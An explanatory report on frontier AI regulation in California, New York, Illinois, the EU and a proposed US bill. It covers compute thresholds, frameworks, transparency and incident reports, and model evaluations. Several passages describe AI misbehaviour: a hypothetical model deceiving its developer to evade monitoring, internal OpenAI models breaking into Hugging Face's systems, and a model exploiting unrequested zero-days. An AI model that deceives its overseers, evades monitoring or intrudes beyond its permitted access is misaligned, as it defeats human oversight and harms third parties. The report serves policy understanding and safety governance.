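# Compliance requirements for frontier AI deployment: capability reports, outside testing, incident reporting and vendor attestations

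## What are the four requirements, and where do they come from?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. A company trains one at great expense, and the result can write software, answer scientific questions or operate other computer programs on a user's behalf. Since 2023 governments have worried that such a model could help someone build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack with no human directing it, or escape its developer's control. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws in response. Those laws, and the codes and contracts around them, rely on four recurring requirements:

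- A capability report is the developer's own account of what a model can do, which dangers the developer looked for and what it found.
- Outside testing means that someone independent of the developer examines the model and tries to make it fail or cause harm.
- Incident reporting obliges the developer to tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong.
- A vendor attestation is a formal statement to customers, from the seller or from an assessor acting for it, that a product or process meets stated safety conditions.

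They do not have equal legal weight. Capability reports and incident reports are statutory duties in all three US states. Outside testing is mostly something a developer must describe if it happens. Attestations come largely from contracts and purchasing rules. The closest the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes to regulating them is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. (Catastrophic risk, in the state laws, is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind.)

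CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine state, international and company schemes, also identifies four common elements, but different ones: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Developers do most of this work internally, and others learn how good it was through reports, outside tests, incident notices and attestations.

### The actors, and the thing they are responsible for

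The company that trains a model is its developer. Under US state laws, a developer becomes a "frontier developer" once training passes a compute threshold, and a "large" one with high revenue has heavier duties. Under the EU AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops a model or system and places it on the market.

An external evaluator tests the model, while an auditor checks whether the company follows its stated practices and the law, and might never run the model. People often confuse the two. The enrolled text of the Illinois bill requires an annual compliance audit but does not require any outsider to test a model, although CSIS lists Illinois as a state that made third-party model evaluations a hard obligation.

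The regulator receives the reports. In Illinois, this is the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, alongside the Attorney General, who alone can sue for most of the penalties. In the EU, it is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The vendor sells access to the model. It is often the developer, but it may be a software firm that has built a product on someone else's model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product, such as a bank running an AI agent in its payments department.

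The Illinois Act defines "deploying" a frontier model as making it available to a third party. The developer therefore deploys the model, and the bank usually does not, even though it would be called the deployer in everyday usage and under EU law. This definition fits the California and New York laws, which, CSIS notes, place obligations only on model developers.

That matters because a bank runs a model with a system built around it. A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. A system is everything someone builds around the model: the standing instructions, the databases it can read, the accounts it can draw on, the filters on its output, and the employee who approves large transfers. The same model can be used in a homework helper and a payments agent. Testing the model provides some information about both, but it cannot show whether the payments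 agent has permission to empty an account. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" where the model did not materially contribute.

### One release from start to finish

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a model in March 2028, when every part of the Illinois Act will apply.

The work starts well before March. The developer must already have published a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework also defines capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon. The developer's staff test the new model against those thresholds, add safeguards where the results show they are needed, and review the results and safeguards before deciding whether to release the model. If the developer uses an external evaluator,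 the evaluator normally gets access at this stage. The developer's own engineers may have been working with the model for months by then, so the Act also covers internal use. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the developer sends the state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

The developer publishes a transparency report on or before release day. The report includes basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. It may put this information in a system card, the technical document that AI companies already tend to publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of material it removed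 and why.

The bank then buys access to the model. Its lawyers ask for assurances, and the vendor might attest that it tested the model under its published framework and that an assessor has reviewed its security controls. When the bank connects the model to its payment system, it builds an agent, but the Act does not require the bank to report on that agent.

In June the agent pays a batch of forged invoices and the bank loses $3 million. This is not a "critical safety incident", the category that Illinois requires developers to report, because nobody was hurt and the loss is far below the catastrophic threshold. In July the developer's staff discover that the model has been deceiving them to get around the company's monitoring. The deception happened outside any test meant to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk, so the developer has 72 hours to report it. The report needs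 a date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short plain description. The public will not see it, because the Act exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the agency must publish anonymised and aggregated information each year from 2029. At some point in the year, an auditor also checks whether the developer did what its framework and the Act required.

### From company promises to statutes

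Nearly every step in that sequence began as a voluntary commitment by companies. In July 2023 seven American firms, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models internally and externally before release and to report capabilities and limitations publicly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for severe risks. CSIS counts 20 signatories and places the Seoul text among the lightest of the nine schemes it compared.

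California tried to go much further that year. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely (a "kill switch") and imposed duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power. Industry opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what the state should do instead.

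*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) took no position on any particular bill but proposed an approach it called "trust but verify". It argued, roughly, that governments should require developers to publish information because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and research shows "systemic opacity" in the industry, including about safety practices and testing before release. The history of consumer products and of the energy industry suggests that a company's account of its own product needs checking, so in the report's view policy should also protect whistleblowers and give outside evaluators legal safe harbour. Because no set of precautions will catch everything before release, governments also need a system for reporting adverse events afterwards. Three of the four requirements are recognisable in this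 argument, but attestations to business customers are not a separate part of it.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain powers to verify the companies' claims. The disclosure provisions survived the legislature more fully than the verification provisions. According to CSIS, legislators added an outside-evaluation duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage, and New York's RAISE Act lost a similar clause after fierce opposition. Singer and colleagues are broadly sympathetic to the California law but still conclude that the state will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

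So the bills that passed were the ones that resembled what large developers were already doing. The Illinois Act lists ten topics that a framework must address, but it lets the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards. The Act then makes it punishable for developers not to follow their own frameworks, which previously carried no penalty. The risk of a penalty may also give cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

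### What is in force, and what is not

The table separates binding law from voluntary schemes and proposals as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | In force | Signature September 2025; effect from 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) | Enacted for later | Signature December 2025; effect from 1 January 2027 |
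| Illinois SB 315 (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | Enacted for later | Signature July 2026; effect from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; one accepted way to show compliance with the Act | Publication July 2025 |
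| US executive order on access to models before release | Voluntary | June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed | Introduction 23 July 2026 |
| Australia's obligations for AI developers | Proposed | Government announcement 2026 |

Law firms' summaries leave different impressions of when the Illinois Act begins. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 2027 for "disclosure" and 2028 for the framework and audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds whistleblower protection to the 2027 group. Neither gives a clear date for transparency reports or incident reports. Under the enrolled text, the whole Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only the framework and the audit have a later start date. Transparency reports, incident reports and the quarterly summaries on internal use have no separate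 date, so they begin in 2027 along with the disclosure statement, a registration form covering ownership and contacts.

During 2027, a large developer must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not yet require. This should cause little trouble, since California has required such a framework since January 2026.

The word "voluntary" also needs qualifying for the executive order. According to CSIS, the order lets participating companies give the federal government access to models before release. Five developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, have testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models. But on 12 June 2026 the government used export controls, which are mandatory, to block foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A company deciding whether to join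 the voluntary scheme would take that into account.

### Will federal law displace the state laws?

Congress could override every US state law in the table with federal law, a power called preemption. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws together a de facto national standard, because developers of frontier models operate nationwide. The laws are not especially partisan. For example, LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Illinois Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

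The Trump administration has opposed such laws for some time. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December the president signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the administration argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is inherently interstate and bears on foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and would still control their own use of AI.

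The complaint about a patchwork of state laws has some merit, because fifty different definitions of a reportable incident would be a nuisance with no safety benefit. But the three enacted laws share most of their definitions, which weakens the complaint, at least for frontier models. CSIS also argues that states have served as test beds and that Congress could borrow what worked. The harder disagreement is over what, if anything, would replace the state duties once federal law removed them.

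Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have offered successive proposals. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal attempt so far but advised against passing it as written. The commentary argued that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

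In July the pair introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, require large developers to publish frameworks and undergo annual compliance audits, and license independent organisations to assess the largest developers. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes auditing of frontier AI, welcomed the bill's narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases but asked for further changes.

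The FRONTIER Act was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may want something stricter, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. For now, no federal statute displaces the three state laws. Even if the FRONTIER Act passed quickly, its duties would not apply at once, because it gives developers at least a year after enactment to publish a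 framework and arrange an audit.

The Illinois Act provides for a federal standard that does not preempt state law. The state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent. A developer that declares its intent to meet the federal standard, and does meet it, then counts as complying with the Act to that extent. The federal rules must include incident reporting and independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. The June executive order mainly arranges voluntary access, so it does not seem to qualify.

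## Which companies and models are covered?

The California, New York and Illinois laws use the same two tests, which are the computing power used to train a model and its developer's revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model learns from a broad body of data and can be adapted to many tasks. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

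The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate training compute. In one example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 20,000 chips would take about four months to reach 10^26 operations.

California counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modifications. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, so some duties can apply before the model is finished.

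A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. A small laboratory inside a big technology group therefore counts as large. Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions but sold little does not count as large. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at $100 million. The California State Assembly (2025) records that raising it was one of several changes meant to answer opponents, and that another was to stop covering models below the compute threshold.

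### Who owes what

In California the duties divide like this:

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
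| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation, and tell them their rights | Every frontier developer |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large developers only |
| Add risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators to the transparency report | Large developers only |
| Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers only |
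| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Large developers only |

The basic transparency report consists of product information and contact details, and it need not mention danger. The statute's civil penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that skipped its report would not face that penalty.

Illinois and New York follow much the same pattern, although Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois's annual audit requirement applies only to large developers.

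The FRONTIER Act, a bill proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives, would divide frontier developers into three tiers. Ordinary frontier developers would face no financial test. A developer would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, again counting affiliates. For very large developers, those thresholds would be $5 billion and $10 billion, and only this group would need an assessment by a licensed verification organisation.

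Under the bill's spending test, a start-up with $60 million in sales over three years and $2 billion in development costs would count as large, though it would not under the state laws. A company with no revenue would still fall outside the upper tiers, however much it spent.

### A bank that fine-tunes a model

Many companies adapt a model that someone else trained. Whether this makes them frontier developers under SB 53 depends on two definitions in the law that are easily confused.

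Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The bank fine-tunes the model on its own payment records, which adds 10^22 operations, or about four days on 64 H100 chips. The total is now 2.0001 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold, so the bank's version is a frontier model.

The bank is still not a frontier developer. The definition covers someone who trains such a model, but only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the threshold. The bank has used 10^22 operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so none of the duties in the table apply to it.

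It could be argued that the bank is covered. The definition of a developer refers back to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which include the rule that the original run counts. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a practitioner's guide, describes a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model above the cumulative threshold, and omits the words about the person's own use. On this reading the bank would probably be a large developer too, since the revenue test counts all revenue and not just revenue from AI. But the narrower reading seems right, because the broader one gives the words "the person has used" little effect and fits badly with a statute whose findings are about tracking the frontier of AI research.

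The narrower reading leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26. Neither company has used 10^26 operations itself, so the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to report on it. This is conceivable, though the second company would need a large budget to run the same 20,000 chips for roughly three weeks.

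### The same bank under EU rules

The EU sets its thresholds lower and has no revenue tier. Under the Commission's indicative criteria, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which adds duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, notes that these duties bind companies that decline to sign the Code of Practice, such as Meta.

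A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the 10^25 threshold. The provider can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept safeguards as evidence that a model poses no systemic risk, because it treats them as a way of managing that risk. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Open-source models lose their usual exemptions once they count as systemic-risk models.

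Under the guidelines, whether a company that modifies someone else's model is covered depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. In the bank's case, the threshold is a third of 2 × 10^26, or about 6.7 × 10^25, which is nearly 7,000 times the 10^22 the bank used. If the bank did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the threshold would be a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is still more than 300 times what the bank used.

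So the bank does not become the provider of the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning stays outside the rules for model providers. The Commission chose a relative test because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would have treated modifiers of large models more harshly. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications currently meet the test. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

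A company that passed the one-third threshold with a systemic-risk model would take on the systemic-risk duties for its modified version. California has no equivalent rule for modifiers. A company there could double the training compute of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations without becoming a frontier developer, at least on the narrower reading.

### What "deploy" means, and what happens to internal use

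Under SB 53, deploying a frontier model triggers the requirement to publish a transparency report. A developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. Selling access over the internet and publishing the weights both count. Giving the model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not, so a developer can send an unreleased model to an external evaluator without publishing a report first.

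SB 53 places the reporting duty on frontier developers. The duty would not apply to a bank that used a vendor's model to run a chatbot on its website, even though the bank might well be making the model available to third parties.

The definition also means that a developer can use a new model internally without publishing a transparency report, but SB 53 covers internal use in other ways. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's own development, storage or use of a model. A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house, and how it handles the risk that a model will get around oversight. It also sends the state summaries of its internal-use assessments, and the state's incident form includes a question about whether internal use was involved.

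The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will not see them. A smaller frontier developer does not have to send them. If it keeps its model in-house, its main duty to the state is to report critical safety incidents.

Coverage under EU law depends first on whether a provider has placed a model on the market. The Commission considers a model to be on the market even if a company uses it only internally, as long as the internal processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the Union.

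Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, discusses whether models used only inside a company are covered. The paper follows a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Coverage is harder to determine for a model used only to help build the next one. The next model will be a product, but whether the research model is "essential" to providing it is a matter of degree, and the guidelines give no example of such a case.

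### What binds the company that uses the model

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois bind only developers, so they would not require the bank in the example to produce a framework, report or notice even if it connected a frontier model to every account it holds. The bank's obligations come from banking law, consumer law and its contracts.

The EU AI Act does regulate deployers, and for them the purpose of the system matters more than the compute behind it. Article 26 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include systems for screening job applicants or judging whether a person is creditworthy. A deployer of such a system must:

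- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to carry it out;
- monitor how the system works, and notify others of serious incidents;
- keep the logs that the system generates automatically, generally for at least six months.

This list probably wouldn't cover the bank's payments agent if it only settled suppliers' invoices, but it would cover the same model if the bank used it to score individual loan applicants. A bank that builds its own system may also be that system's provider under the Act, and providers have more duties.

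None of the Article 26 duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the same new dates for providers and deployers: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The delay should give the EU's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that companies will use to comply.

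Deployers already have a lighter duty to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The postponement also does not change the rules on general-purpose models, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

### Is compute the right test?

The EU threshold has drawn the most criticism, some of it from the independent chairs who drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice on systemic risk. In a statement accompanying the chapter, they said they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one provider may have a dozen models, but the criticism is still valid. The Act defines systemic risk in relation to the most advanced models, and a fixed threshold will eventually cover models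 that are far less advanced.

The chairs asked the Commission to update the threshold, create a quick way for providers to contest it, and explore tests based on capability. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes 10^25 as roughly the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and recalls that the chairs had publicly suggested moving to 10^26. Under the Code, a provider that has shown its strongest model to be safe has much less to do for weaker models with similar safeguards.

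Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, though, the Commission had not committed to an update. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to cross the 10^25 threshold within months.

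Raising the compute threshold would exclude models that are no longer advanced, but it would not help catch dangerous models that took relatively little compute. A developer can produce such a model through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute that went into the stronger model does not count towards the new model's total. Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. It is therefore hard to defend the FRONTIER Act's review process, in which the responsible official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency but could only raise the thresholds.

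The case for compute is mostly practical. A developer has to reserve chips before training, so it can work out in advance whether the law will apply. Capability tests need at least a partly trained model, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. Compute is also a single number that a company can estimate fairly easily, and the guidelines accept an error margin of 30%. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable basis for now. SB 53 directs California's reviewers to favour definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify, and it is hard to think of a capability test that meets all three criteria as well as compute does.

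That is a good argument for using compute as a first filter, but it fits the EU better than California because only the EU has a second stage. There, providers can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold regardless of capability, so the definition includes a mediocre model above the threshold and excludes a model below it that could help someone build a weapon. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

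An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with an annual review. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature will have to pass another act to change them.

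## What must a developer report about a model's capabilities?

A large frontier developer that operates in California and has signed the EU Code of Practice describes the same model to three audiences. It publishes a frontier AI framework and a transparency report for the public, sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from internal use, and gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report. Only SB 53 is in force among the three US state laws, so developers currently write these documents to fit its wording and that of the Code.

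### The framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches ten topics:

- adopting national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
- setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and assessing models against them;
- applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
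- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- organising internal governance so that staff carry out these processes;
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

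A requirement to "describe how" is fairly weak. The California Legislature left the thresholds and safeguards to the developer, as Illinois did, and set no number of outside tests. A developer that seldom uses outside evaluators could probably satisfy the fifth topic by saying so. The framework binds the developer once it is published. The developer must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

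The European Commission's Code requires more of its signatories. Each signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. It must explain which safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It must also send the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of the framework's final approval.

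OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the company's Californian framework and the public summary of its European one. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. It has no table of tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. The Code always calls for tiers for four risks, including harmful manipulation, so the public document alone would fall short, but the version held by the AI Office may contain more.

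### The transparency report

A frontier developer's basic transparency report gives the developer's website and contact details, along with the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer also summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took under its framework.

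SB 53 does not specify how detailed a summary must be. Two sentences naming the risks assessed and stating that the model stayed within the thresholds would arguably be enough, although the Attorney General might disagree. The legislature encouraged developers to match industry best practice but did not require them to.

A developer must also report on a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, and it explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. This gives some discretion to a company that updates its models every few weeks. One document can cover several models. For example, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September 2026, and added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September.

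### Summaries of risk from internal use

These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer notifies the Office of Emergency Services in writing of another reasonable schedule. They cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, which suggests that a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise. SB 53 does not prescribe what the summaries must contain. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

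Serious problems can appear during internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. Staff saw failures that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so they paused access and built new evaluations from what they had learned.

Developers publish some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models as well as released ones and describes how the company monitors internal use. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through the company's internal use than through customers' use. If that is right, the assessment of internal use is the most important one, and Californians are not entitled to read it.

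### The EU Model Report

The Model Report is the fullest of these documents. In it, a signatory of the Code must justify its conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also explain who or what influenced the decision to proceed.

The evidence behind that conclusion includes:

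- all evaluation results relevant to understanding systemic risk, with an account of the tasks, the scoring and any human baselines;
- how the evaluators elicited the model's abilities, meaning the prompts, tools, extra training or computing time they used to get its best performance;
- a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the fully elicited model;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any particular runs that shaped the provider's view of a risk;
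- the safeguards and their limitations, and the security measures that protect the model;
- reports from outside evaluators, where confidentiality allows, or a justification for not using any;
- a high-level description of how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how later versions may differ.

The random samples can reveal a badly run test when the score alone would not. Suppose a model fails 80 of 100 questions about making a pathogen more dangerous. The samples might show that the model refused to answer, or that a software fault cut its answers short. In either case, the score would not show whether the model had the knowledge. The AI Office can ask for more samples if five are too few.

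The Code also requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is accurate for the test as run), external validity (the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. Testers must try at least as hard to elicit dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. They should also have enough time, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases.

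If a provider places a model on the EU market on Tuesday 1 June 2027, its Model Report is due that day. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the report up to 15 business days later, by 22 June. In that case, it must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. People could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees its full evaluation results.

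The provider must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's original justification has been materially weakened. Such grounds can include new capabilities, access to new tools, a change in how customers build the model into their systems, a serious incident or near miss, and research that undermines the original tests. If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

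A provider must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it at the top of the range within a month, or if the model counts as no riskier than one already assessed. OpenAI's framework restates this commitment slightly more loosely. Under it, OpenAI will "determine whether to update" the report every six months, except where capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exception does not include the word "materially", and it covers the model's tendencies and access to tools as well as its capabilities.

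### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold commits the developer to safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company uses alongside its legal framework, sets two such thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

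In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. The top cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* has almost the same wording.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability. *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

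Astra first scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find. Experts then directed it at a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built a chain of attacks that took over the computer when the browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

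None of these results automatically meant that Astra had crossed the threshold. The definition refers to "many" systems without giving a number, and the successes OpenAI describes involve browser software and an operating system. The company seems to have chosen the cautious reading, but the definition was vague enough that it could have waited for more evidence. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluations can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment".

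After the August finding, OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, tightened access to the weights and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Before release, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, then decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient.

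Anthropic relies on similar judgement for biological and chemical weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help make known weapons (the CB-1 threshold) but not novel ones (CB-2), because the model's failures limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic's August report, published the month before that card, records changes to the thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research.

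### What an outsider can see

The system card for Astra shows how much of this reporting reaches the public. In the table, "public" means the card contains the required information, "summarised" means the card gives less than the Code requires in a Model Report, and "confidential" means the regulator receives the material but the developer need not publish it.

| Item | Required by | Visibility | What the card shows |
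|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | SB 53 | Public | 3 September 2026 |
| Results of catastrophic risk assessments | SB 53 | Public | The Critical rating for cyber capability and the reasons for it |
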